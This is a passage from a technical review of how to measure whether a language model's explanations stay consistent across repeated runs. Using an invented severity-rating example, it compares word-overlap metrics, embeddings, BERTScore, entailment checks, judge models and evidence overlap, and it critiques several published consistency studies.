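With explanation 3 as the candidate and explanation 1 as the reference, the four shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, and BLEU is 0.70. Swapping the two gives 0.71, so anyone comparing repeated runs has to choose a direction or average both. Explanations 1 and 2 share no pair of neighbouring words, so $p_2$ is zero and the whole product is zero.

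Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole test set, where a share of zero is extremely rare, and warned that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgments. Software that scores single sentences commonly replaces the zeros with small numbers, so the score depends on the numbers chosen. Good texts can also score low. On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored only 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two.

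### The five runs compared

The table gives the scores for run 1 paired with each of the other runs. Levenshtein and ROUGE-L compare words. SequenceMatcher compares characters, with run 1 as the first text. BLEU uses run 1 as the reference.

| Run 1 with | Relation | Jaccard | Levenshtein | SequenceMatcher | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 5 | Same sentence, different label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
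| Run 3 | Opposite fact, same label | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Run 2 | Same reason, same label | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Run 4 | Different reason, same label | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 |

*(Invented example.)*

All five measures score the contradiction far higher than the paraphrase. Three of them also score run 4, which gives an unrelated reason, slightly higher than run 2, which gives the same reason in other words. ROUGE-L scores run 2 higher than run 4, but only because explanations 1 and 2 both contain "the" twice. SequenceMatcher gives 0.29 for two sentences with one word in common, mostly because some of their letters match by chance.

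The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, a model's paraphrases often keep the names and technical terms of the source document, which raises their scores. But the error with run 3 is common to all measures of this kind, because "no" is one short word and they give it no more weight than any other. To correct this, other methods try to compare meaning, using embeddings or a model that checks whether one sentence follows from another.

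### Which pairs enter the average?

Most studies report one number for many explanations, and that number depends on which pairs the researchers compared. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) averages each response's similarity to all the others and then averages the results, which gives the mean over all pairs. For the five runs, the mean Jaccard index over all ten pairs is 0.32. The six pairs that share the winning label have a mean of 0.21. Comparing every later run with the first, as Song and colleagues did with their edit-based score, gives 0.50. Using run 2 as the fixed reference gives 0.05, which shows that a fixed reference gives one run far too much influence.

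Whether to compare all pairs of runs or only pairs with the same label depends on the question. All pairs show how much the text varies for someone who sends the request twice. Pairs with the same label show whether the model gives similar reasons when it reaches the same conclusion. In the example, the all-pairs mean of 0.32 is higher than the same-label mean partly because run 5 repeats the sentence from run 1 under a different label. The four pairs with different labels average 0.50, more than twice the same-label mean. A team that reported only the all-pairs mean would count the repeated sentence as a sign of stability, although it is a reason to check whether the explanation supports either label. It seems best to report same-label and different-label pairs separately.

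*EVADE* (2025), a study of errors in human labels, compares only explanations given for the same label and then averages across labels, so every label has equal weight. If five runs split three to two, the single pair from the minority counts as much as the three pairs from the majority combined. A label that only one run returned has no pairs, so the "severe" explanation in the example would be excluded.

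Pooling the same-label pairs from all items would give more weight to items on which the model is stable. An item with five identical labels contributes ten such pairs, while one that splits three to two contributes four. Averaging within each item first avoids this.

A mean can also be far from every pair's score. In the example, the mean Jaccard score is 0.32, but seven of the ten scores are 0.12 or lower and the other three are 0.90 or higher.

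### Stop words and length

Words such as "the" and "to" occur in almost any pair of sentences, so researchers often delete them, using a list of stop words. This makes sense for explanations 1 and 2, whose only shared word is "the". But many lists include "no" and "not", and applying such a list makes explanations 1 and 3 identical, raising their Jaccard index from 0.90 to 1. A stop word list for explanations should not contain negations, and words such as "only" and "before" may also matter in a severity rating.

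Inserting one "no" lowers the score by 0.10 when the explanation has nine different words, but by only about 0.01 when it has a hundred, so a contradiction is even harder to detect in a long explanation. A difference in length also limits how high the score can be. If one explanation has 10 different words and another has the same 10 plus 30 more, their Jaccard index is 0.25, although the longer one may simply add detail.

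The length of a model's explanations can change during a study. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days and to comment on each in at most 100 characters. When Mistral's chat interface changed halfway through, the average length of its comments on presidential actions rose from 31 to 90 characters. A fall in word overlap between the two halves of the month would have reflected the longer comments as well as any change in the reasons.

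### How alike are explanations of different items?

Explanations of two different incidents can have a Jaccard index of 0.50, which most readers would take as fairly good agreement. Suppose another incident in the same database gets the explanation "The customer needed a refund after the chatbot advised waiting." It shares six of twelve distinct words with explanation 1, so it also scores 0.50, although it is about a different person and a different harm. If a model uses the same sentence pattern for every report, explanations that share only that pattern will still score well above 0.

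Language models can repeat both grammatical patterns and whole explanations. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) examined repeated sequences of parts of speech in model output and found many of the same sequences in the training data. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of news events and asked how each event's effects would spread through financial markets. For every link between an event and a market indicator, the model had to choose "positive" or "negative" and explain the mechanism. Several models reused explanations across events. In the case studies, some reused explanations did not account for the circumstances of the event, and some labels contradicted the explanations next to them. A model that attached one stock sentence to every record would have perfect explanation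 similarity between runs.

The remedy is to estimate a floor from explanations of different items. The program pairs each explanation with explanations that the same model wrote for other items under the same prompt, and averages their similarity. The other items should have the same label, so that the floor includes phrases that the model attaches to every "moderate" rating. If $S$ is the mean similarity between runs on the same item and $F$ is the floor, then

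$$\frac{S - F}{1 - F}$$

expresses how far the similarity rises above the floor, in the same form as the chance-corrected coefficients for labels. A raw similarity of 0.60 becomes 0.56 with a floor of 0.10, but only 0.20 with a floor of 0.50. Reporting $S$ and $F$ separately is even more useful, because readers can then see how repetitive the model's style is.

A floor can also show that a low score is better than it looks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models select items from a list of 200 constraints, 30 times each, and compared the selections with the Jaccard index. The averages ranged from 0.07 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.41 for GPT-5.5. Random selection would have given 0.054, so all ten models were more consistent than chance, some only barely. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) gives no such floor for the word overlap between brief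 justifications from different models for their scores of the same texts. The average Jaccard index was between 0.15 and 0.31, depending on what the models were scoring. Judging whether 0.15 is low would require knowing how similar justifications for different texts are.

Vasilyev compared items directly by treating consistency as a search problem. For each policy, Vasilyev deleted function words from a chatbot's 30 comments in one of the two daily runs and averaged their word frequencies. Vasilyev then ranked all the chatbot's comments from the other run by their similarity to this average. If the wording is specific to each policy and stable across runs, the 30 comments on the same policy should rank first. The ranking score, mean average precision, is 1 if this happens for every policy and about 0.025 if the comments on the 40 presidential actions are ranked at random. Average scores were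 between 0.92 and 0.95 with word frequencies and with each of three embedding models.

The comments were therefore far from interchangeable, which rules out the stock-sentence problem. But Vasilyev points out that part of the success comes from topic words that any chatbot would use for a given policy. Two comments on a healthcare law will both mention insurance, even if one praises its coverage and the other objects to its cost. A floor from unrelated items is therefore too low, because two explanations can score above it by sharing a topic even if they give different reasons. A floor from similar items is stricter. In the severity example, these would be other reports in which a chatbot delayed somebody's medical treatment.

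### Thresholds for a pass

Some researchers turn similarity scores into a verdict. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, repeatedly asked language models 40 questions about cybersecurity, of which 33 asked for information and seven described a situation. They compared every pair of answers to a question with the Jaccard index, SequenceMatcher, Levenshtein similarity and cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the texts. A pair passed a measure if it reached a threshold:

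| Setting | Jaccard and cosine | SequenceMatcher and Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 60% |

A pair passed overall if it passed a chosen number of the four measures. A model was consistent on a question if 80% of the pairs passed, and consistent overall if it was consistent on 80% of the questions.

The verdicts depended almost entirely on the settings. On the information questions, every model passed at least one version of the test at the low setting, but none passed the version that required pairs to pass all four measures. At the medium setting with two measures required, only GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 passed. At the high setting, no model passed any version. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that the models are often inconsistent and therefore untrustworthy for cybersecurity. Their data could equally support the claim that all the models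 were consistent.

Patwardhan and colleagues set lower thresholds for SequenceMatcher and Levenshtein because these two score reworded text lower. They did not base the thresholds on human judgments or on a comparison between unrelated answers. They treat high Jaccard and cosine scores as signs that the information is consistent, and high scores on the other two as signs that the explanation is consistent. The severity example shows why this doesn't work. Explanations 1 and 3 contradict each other on whether the patient needed hospital care, yet they would pass all four measures at the high setting if the cosine compares word counts.

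Patwardhan and colleagues also do not specify whether their Jaccard sets contain words or characters. Jaccard similarity averaged between 79% and 90% on the information questions, while Levenshtein similarity was between 33% and 51%. The Jaccard figures are surprisingly high for word overlap between long, differently worded answers. Sets of characters would explain them, because any two English texts use nearly the same letters. Explanations 1 and 2 have a Jaccard index of 0.05 for words but 0.71 for letters, which is enough to pass the low threshold. SequenceMatcher averages were only 10% to 31%, perhaps partly because its default setting discards common characters in long texts.

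Under the 80% rule for pairs, whether a question passes depends on the number of runs, which Patwardhan and colleagues do not state. With five runs, one answer that resembles none of the others makes four of the ten pairs dissimilar, so the question fails even if the other four answers are identical. With fewer than ten runs, one such answer is enough to fail the question.

Patwardhan and colleagues also looked at some of the scored answers. Cohere's model had its lowest SequenceMatcher and Levenshtein scores on a question about web response codes, although its answers gave the same explanations in different amounts of detail. Meta's OPT, an older model, counted as perfectly consistent because it returned identical text every time, but it wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency when asked about the CIA triad, a standard term for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

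Other thresholds have no firmer basis. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) counts a Levenshtein similarity below 0.7 as low for programs that GPT-4 wrote at temperature 0. A pair at 0.65 would count as dissimilar there but pass the strictest setting of Patwardhan and colleagues. Code and prose may well need different thresholds, so a threshold has to be based on examples of the task at hand. A team could have people mark a sample of pairs as giving the same reason or different ones, and then check whether any threshold separates the two groups. No threshold would separate pairs like those in the severity example.

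## How can one tell whether two explanations give the same reason?

In the severity example, word overlap scores explanation 3, which contradicts explanation 1, as far more similar to it than explanation 2, which paraphrases it. A measure of meaning should reverse this ranking.

Two runs can also give different reasons that are both valid. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI outputs, asks for stable explanations of identical inputs but notes that one event often has several valid reasons. For example, explanation 4 mentions a single victim and no lasting injury, which is compatible with explanation 1. A single similarity score cannot distinguish an additional reason from a contradiction, because both can produce a low value.

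### Sentence embeddings

If $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings of two explanations, that is, the lists of numbers that represent them, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* used it to compare the eight completed documentation forms. The mean over all pairs of runs was 0.664, with 0.921 for factual questions such as the publication reference and 0.750 for descriptions of the data and sources. Whether 0.664 is "moderate" consistency, as the study concludes, depends on how high the similarity is between forms for different papers.

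Embeddings capture the topic of a text well but can miss the one fact that matters. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a model replace the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers, for example by naming Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The correct and false versions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the words "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

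*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a software check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of the 15 faithful rewrites or the 56 that changed the meaning. Those 56 all scored at least 0.83, and one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

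Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a change of only a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. In Frias's test sentences, reversals had a mean Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases had a mean of 0.06. In the severity example, explanation 3 likewise reverses explanation 1, and explanation 2 paraphrases it. The reversal changed the embedding less than the paraphrase in all 180 comparisons of such sentences, so cosine similarity will probably fail on the severity example too.

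Embeddings may still contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine configurations would rank a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These figures are rough because each group contained only ten pairs, but they suggest that the better models' embeddings do reflect negation and that differences in wording obscure it.

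Training can strengthen that signal, but mainly for the errors it targets. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained an embedding model on negated and paraphrased sentences. After training, negating a translation lowered its score by 0.65, up from 0.14, but replacing a number lowered it by only 0.02, up from 0.01. Such a model should detect the "no" in explanation 3, but it could still miss a change from two days in hospital to twenty. Hoche and colleagues trained a model on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, which reduced the similarity of their altered pairs from 0.91 to 0.45. Those answers mostly depend on one fact, whereas an explanation may contain several.

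### Similar rationales for different scores

If cosine similarity measured agreement, it should fall when two raters reach different conclusions. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), seven models and a certified human rater scored 30 emails by US college students learning Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 6, and gave a rationale for each score. The table shows the mean cosine similarity between the model's rationale and the human's, with the number of emails in parentheses.

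| Model | Same score | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) |

For six of the seven models, similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, though the Gemini 2.0 result is based on a single email. Hua and colleagues contradict their own figures in their discussion, where they state that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched.

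Most of the increases are small enough to be due to chance, and the two columns cover different emails, so the study doesn't show that disagreement makes rationales more similar. But it doesn't support treating a high cosine as agreement either. Both raters discuss the same email under the same criteria, and a remark about frequent but harmless grammar mistakes can justify a 3 as easily as a 4. Hua and colleagues also removed stop words before computing the embeddings, using a standard list that includes "no" and "not".

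The same problem affects repeated runs, since explanations for "moderate" and for "severe" will mention the same patient, chatbot and hospital. If pairs of explanations with different labels score about as high as pairs with the same label, the score probably reflects the report's topic more than the reasons for the label.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts token by token. A language model gives every token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, and the program matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the token embeddings of one text and $y_1,\dots,y_l$ those of the other, all scaled to length 1, then

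$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_j\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_i\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For explanations 1 and 2, this gives partial credit for pairs such as "chatbot" and "bot" or "waiting" and "delay", which word overlap counts as unrelated. It also gives explanations 1 and 3 a nearly perfect score, because all ten words of explanation 1 have a near-perfect match in explanation 3, and only the word "no" in explanation 3 lacks a close match. If "no" scored 0.5 and every other word scored 1, $F$ would be 0.98.

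Antonyms cause a similar failure because they occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) found that translations with one critical error, such as a word replaced by its opposite, still had an average BERTScore of 0.85.

BERTScore values also fall within only a small part of the scale. Zhang and colleagues recommend subtracting a baseline $b$, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and dividing by $1-b$. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. This is the same correction as the floor for word overlap. Because the baseline comes from unrelated texts, it is too low for explanations of the same incident.

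Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, had 12 models write clinical notes from 112 conversations between doctors and patients, ten times each. The median BERTScore between runs was above 96% for every model, although the median share of identical pairs ranged from 0% to 100%. Carandang and colleagues conclude that the notes kept their meaning despite different wording. This may be true for most of the content, but a wrong dose or a missing "not" in a long note barely changes the score. Even the smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored 80% against notes written by experts, so 96% is weaker evidence of the same meaning than it seems.

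BERTScore can change little even when the answers become much more varied. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 100 multiple-choice questions ten times each, in Standard American English and in African American English. For GPT-4, the entropy of the answers rose from 0.54 in Standard American English to 0.90 in African American English, while BERTScore fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. Across all seven models, entropy rose by 0.27 to 0.47 and BERTScore fell by 0.02 to 0.04.

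### Comparison with human ratings

*Estimating LLM Consistency* compared these measures with the judgments of 2,976 people. Three open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered 100 prompts ten times. Half the prompts were questions about a short story, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. This produced 2,938 distinct pairs of responses. Each participant rated five pairs for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale, so each pair had about five ratings. The researchers dropped each pair's highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

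They then computed Spearman's correlation between the ratings and four automatic scores. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.75 |
| BLEU | 0.74 |
| ROUGE | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 |

The measures meant to capture meaning were hardly better than those that count shared words. No measure was best throughout. Sentence embeddings had the highest correlation for Llama's responses but the lowest of the four for Mistral's, which were the longest. Correlations were mostly lower for the real conversations (0.51 to 0.70) than for the story questions.

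With so few ratings per pair, the human averages are noisy too, which limits how high any correlation can be. The test also doesn't show how often a measure misses a contradiction. A measure can rank thousands of ordinary pairs fairly well and still fail on the few where one answer reverses the other, and those few may matter most to someone checking explanations in incident records.

The researchers propose estimating consistency from the model's token probabilities and logits instead. They combine 16 statistics, such as the average entropy per token, in a linear formula fitted to the human ratings. The formula's estimates correlated with the ratings about as well as sentence embeddings did (0.82 against 0.81 after averaging over pairs) and require only one response. However, many commercial services don't provide these data, and the formula cannot show which two explanations disagree or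 why. The researchers also recommend that future studies include human ratings, which seems more useful for explanations.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to group answers by meaning:

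1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing group.
3. Add it to a group if each answer entails the other in the context of the question. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, as one would over labels.

They tried an NLI model and general language models for the comparison and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

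This method should catch the negation, because explanations 1 and 3 cannot both be true. Explanation 2 is harder, because admission to a ward implies hospital care but not the reverse, and "the patient" might be a woman. A strict comparison therefore puts explanation 2 in a separate group, although it gives the same reason as explanations 1 and 5. The five runs then form four groups with an entropy of 1.92 bits. If explanation 2 joined explanations 1 and 5, the entropy would be 1.37 bits.

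Extra detail often causes such splits. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which some answers stated the exact launch date of a television service and others only the year, so their method wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which several answers correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details, and the entropy rose almost to its maximum. Extracting the short answer before comparing fixed the problem. This is harder to do with an explanation, because the details may be part of the reason.

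Audits have found different error rates for the grouping. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on short answers, with most errors separating responses that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) checked 200 pairs that a small NLI model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two entailment methods agreed with human groupings of ordinary answers on 80% to 89% of pairs, only slightly better than the 79% to 82% for an embedding method.

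An NLI model can also miss changes of meaning. In Frias's study, one model scored 0.83 on a set of rewritten instructions, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 items, so the estimate is uncertain (0.36 to 0.71). Many of its changes, such as "must" becoming "should", were also subtler than a plain negation. A team should test its NLI model on examples from its own task before relying on it.

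A less strict rule would accept a pair if at least one text entails the other. Explanations 1 and 2 would then count as compatible, while explanations 1 and 3 would still conflict. But this rule cannot be used to form groups, because explanations 1 and 3 both entail "The chatbot advised waiting", and that sentence would connect them even though they contradict each other. It is better to report the share of contradictory pairs separately from the share that agree.

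### Claims and argument graphs

Testing entailment between whole texts is harder when they contain several statements. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim could answer, then generated new answers to those questions and compared the answers. A program comparing two existing explanations can instead check each claim in one against the other.

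Explanation 1 contains two main claims: that the chatbot advised waiting and that the patient needed hospital care. Explanation 2 supports both. Explanation 3 supports the first and contradicts the second. This comparison is more useful than a similarity of 0.98 because it shows which fact is disputed.

However, reporting that explanations 1 and 3 agree by 50% would be a mistake, because the need for hospital care probably decides the severity rating, while the advice to wait mainly explains what happened. The percentage also depends on how finely the program splits the text. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) addresses importance by having models decide whether a single reason is sufficient for a verdict or the others are also necessary.

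Argument graphs also record how the claims support the conclusion. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) studied 84 false health claims that cited real scientific papers. Fact-checkers and three language models explained what was wrong with each claim. GPT-5 then turned every explanation into a graph that ran from the claim to the study's context and findings, and then to a premise and a type of fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. Parts of two graphs matched if they named the same fallacy and their components had similar meanings. Three judge models rated this similarity from 0 to 5, and a majority score of at least 3 counted as a match.

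Ghafoor and colleagues found that only 19% of GPT-5's lines of argument matched a human one. They found 82% acceptable when they included those that differed from the human argument but were still well supported, relevant and sufficient. A low match rate between runs could likewise mean that a model gives several good reasons rather than unreliable ones. The acceptance figures warrant some caution because the three models that judged the explanations had also written them, and a single researcher checked whether the arguments fit the papers.

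A graph for explanation 1 would connect the advice to wait with hospital care, and hospital care with "moderate". Explanation 3 has the opposite middle component, so the two middle components should not match. But the rating scale gives 0 to both unrelated and contradictory components, so a team that wants to find contradictions would have to record them separately. For a one-sentence explanation, a graph adds little to a list of claims.

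### Asking a judge model

The simplest method to set up is to ask a language model whether two explanations give the same reason. The prompt can define what counts as the same and allow several answers, such as "same reason", "different but compatible" and "contradictory". A capable model should label explanations 1 and 2 as the same and explanations 1 and 3 as contradictory. Unlike a strict entailment test, it can ignore the difference between hospital care and a ward if that difference doesn't affect the rating.

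This flexibility makes its errors harder to predict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) asked models whether passages from 30 European Court of Human Rights documents were sufficient to justify the outcome. Most of the models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappas of 0.2 to 0.4), and the models often disagreed with each other on the same document. Judging sufficiency is probably harder than recognising a paraphrase, but the result is a reason to compare a model's judgments with people's before relying on them.

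The judge's errors also distort the measurement. Suppose it misjudges 10% of the pairs that give the same reason and 10% of the pairs that don't. Perfectly stable explanations would appear to agree only 90% of the time, and a true agreement of 80% would appear as 74%. If the judge also changes its verdict between runs, some of the apparent instability comes from the judge. Repeating the judgment with the explanations in both orders can reveal this inconsistency, but it multiplies the number of judge calls.

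### Evidence overlap

One can also compare the evidence that the runs cite instead of their wording. The schema can require each run to copy a passage from the source document, as in Suzuki's device assessments, or to give sentence numbers. A program then finds the position of each passage and applies the Jaccard index to the cited sentences. If one run cites sentences 3 and 5 and another cites 5 and 9, the overlap is 1/3. This method doesn't require anyone to judge meaning, and the same records always give the same score. The program can also detect an error when a copied passage doesn't occur in the document.

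However, two runs can read the same passage in opposite ways. If an incident report says "He was taken to hospital, but doctors sent him home without treatment," explanation 1 might cite the sentence as proof that the patient needed hospital care and explanation 3 as proof that he didn't, yet their evidence overlap would be 1. Two runs can also give the same reason with an overlap of 0, for example if the report mentions the hospital visit in both its summary and its timeline and each run cites a different mention. The score also depends on the size of the units, since runs that cite different sentences may still cite the same paragraph. In a very short report, almost any two runs will overlap.

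Evidence overlap therefore works best alongside a check for contradictions. If two explanations cite the same passage and contradict each other, a person can resolve the disagreement by reading that passage. If they cite different passages without contradicting each other, they may give two valid reasons.

### Cost and repeatability

Embeddings take little compute because the model processes each explanation only once. Two-way entailment requires up to $n(n-1)$ checks for $n$ runs because each pair is checked in both directions. That is 20 checks for five runs and 380 for twenty, though comparing each explanation with only one member of each group reduces the number. *HEDGE* (2025), which describes both methods for grouping answers about images, also finds that entailment takes substantially more compute at scale.

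Embedding and NLI models don't normally sample their outputs, so a fixed copy on the same hardware should return almost the same score each time, although a tiny rounding difference could change a decision close to a threshold. But a language model prompted to extract claims, build graphs or act as a judge can vary from run to run, like the model it measures.

| Measure | Detects | Typically misses | Cost | Does the measuring model vary between runs? |
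|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | Shared topic, some paraphrases | Negations, changed facts and numbers | Low: one embedding per explanation | Hardly, if the model is fixed |
| BERTScore | Related words in similar contexts | Negations, antonyms, single errors in long texts | Low to moderate: token matching for each pair | Hardly, if the model is fixed |
| Two-way entailment | Most plain contradictions | Same reason with more or less detail | Moderate: up to two checks per pair | Hardly with a fixed NLI model; yes with a prompted language model |
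| Claim matching | Which facts agree or conflict | Importance of each fact, links between facts | High: splitting, then many checks | Yes, if a language model splits or compares |
| Argument graphs | Differences in how facts support the label | Whether a mismatch is a contradiction or a valid alternative, unless checked separately | Very high: graph building and several judgments | Yes |
| Judge model | Paraphrases, contradictions and differences in importance | Hard to predict; depends on the model and prompt | Moderate to high: at least one request per pair | Yes |
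| Evidence overlap | Citation of the same passage | Opposite readings, different passages for the same point | Very low once runs cite passages | No measuring model |

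## How much less stable are explanations than labels?

Two studies from 2026 measured labels and explanations in the same repeated runs, and in both the labels varied less. The difference ranges from less than one percentage point to about 80, depending on what an explanation has to contain and what counts as a change in it.

### Verdicts that hold while the reasons change

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested how consistently language models judge whether a text follows its instructions. Four models wrote 200 performance reviews and 120 career statements from invented employee data. The same models then judged all 320 texts at temperature 0, answering 15 yes-or-no questions about each text and briefly justifying every answer. Eight of the questions had a checkable answer, such as whether a review stayed within its 200-word limit, and seven were about tone or style. Each model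 judged every text 90 times, in groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs. The judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

The score for the justifications, called reasoning stability, takes four steps:

1. A program extracts the core of each justification. For word counts this is a number, for checks on particular phrases it is usually the quoted words, and for most other checks it is the whole text without punctuation and stop words.
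2. An embedding model turns each extract into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups extracts whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
4. The score is the share of runs in the largest group.

The score for reasons is the share of runs in the largest group, so if that group contains 60 of 90 runs, the score is 67%. Verdict agreement in the study is likewise the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows eight of the 30 checks.

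| Check | Extract compared | Verdict agreement, 90 runs | Reasoning stability, 5 runs | Reasoning stability, 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | Number | 99.6% | 33% | 19% |
| Career statement has at most 500 words | Number | >99.9% | 40% | 30% |
| Statement feels action-oriented | Text | 100% | 42% | 35% |
| Review has a constructive tone | Text | 100% | 62% | 71% |
| Headline works as a slogan | Text | >99.9% | 84% | 83% |
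| Review is valid JSON | Text | 100% | 69% | 88% |
| Review names two listed projects | Quotation | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Review uses the prescribed phrase | Quotation | 99.8% | 99% | 99% |

On 18 of the 30 checks, no judge changed its verdict on any text in 90 runs. The justifications varied far more, and the word counts varied most. For a typical review, only about 17 of the 90 runs gave the same word count. The count might be 185 in one run and 192 in another, but both are below the limit, so the verdict is still "yes".

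The difference almost disappeared when the judge had to find a listed item or a fixed phrase. Reasoning stability averaged 92% for the ten checks scored by quotation and 57% for the fourteen style checks, which ranged from 35% to 83%. Shergadwala attributes this to how much choice the judge has. Only a few project names can show that a review mentions two projects, but many words can show that a text is action-oriented, and the judge cited "transform" in some runs and "lead" in others.

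This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly. The program compared whole justifications for all fourteen style checks, so the score fell both when a run cited a different word and when it made the same point in different wording. One check, whether a review avoids absolute terms such as "always", scored only 47%. A review that avoids these terms contains none to cite, so different choices of evidence can hardly explain the low score, and differences in wording seem a more likely cause.

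### How the score affects the result

The similarity threshold is set as high as 0.95 because embeddings of "155" and "156" are nearly identical, and a looser threshold would have counted them as the same word count. But Shergadwala applied the same threshold to prose, where two sentences with the same meaning can easily score below 0.95. The threshold can also count sentences with opposite meanings as the same, since one of Frias's reversed instructions scored 0.96. Comparing word counts as numbers would have kept 155 and 156 distinct and allowed a separate threshold for sentences, based on examples that people had judged.

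The score also falls as the number of runs increases. For the 200-word check it was 33% with five runs, 27% with ten, 22% with twenty and 19% with all ninety. Any modal share is inflated when there are few runs, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the judges became less consistent. A random choice among ten numbers would score 36% on average with five runs, but only about 15% with ninety. Verdict agreement hardly changed with the number of runs, so the gap between it and the score on this check would be 66 percentage points for a team that made five runs and 80 for a team that made ninety.

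Other scores rose as runs were added. The check for valid JSON went from 69% to 88%, and the check for a constructive tone went from 62% to 71%. The likely cause is that DBSCAN links extracts in chains. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three belong to the same group, even if A and C are far apart. With ninety runs, more intermediate wordings can connect groups that would be separate with five. Bias in the modal share cannot explain the rise, because it only pushes scores down as the sample grows. The 19% for word counts and the 71% for tone are therefore not on the same scale, and the difference between them partly reflects the method.

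Verdict agreement has the opposite weakness, because it looks too good when nearly every text gets the same answer. In a check on whether the headline of a career statement contains an active verb, the verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact of the lopsided answers, but it also suggests that the rarer verdict was not very repeatable, as in the earlier example of two runs that never agreed on a "yes". The 0.52 is an average, and it is somewhat inflated because Shergadwala entered a kappa of 1 wherever the verdicts were unanimous. On the same check, 97% of runs quoted the same words from the headline. Headlines differ from text to text, so few quotations would match by chance. If both scores were corrected for chance, the explanation may well turn out to be more stable than the verdict on this check.

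### Different evidence for the same label

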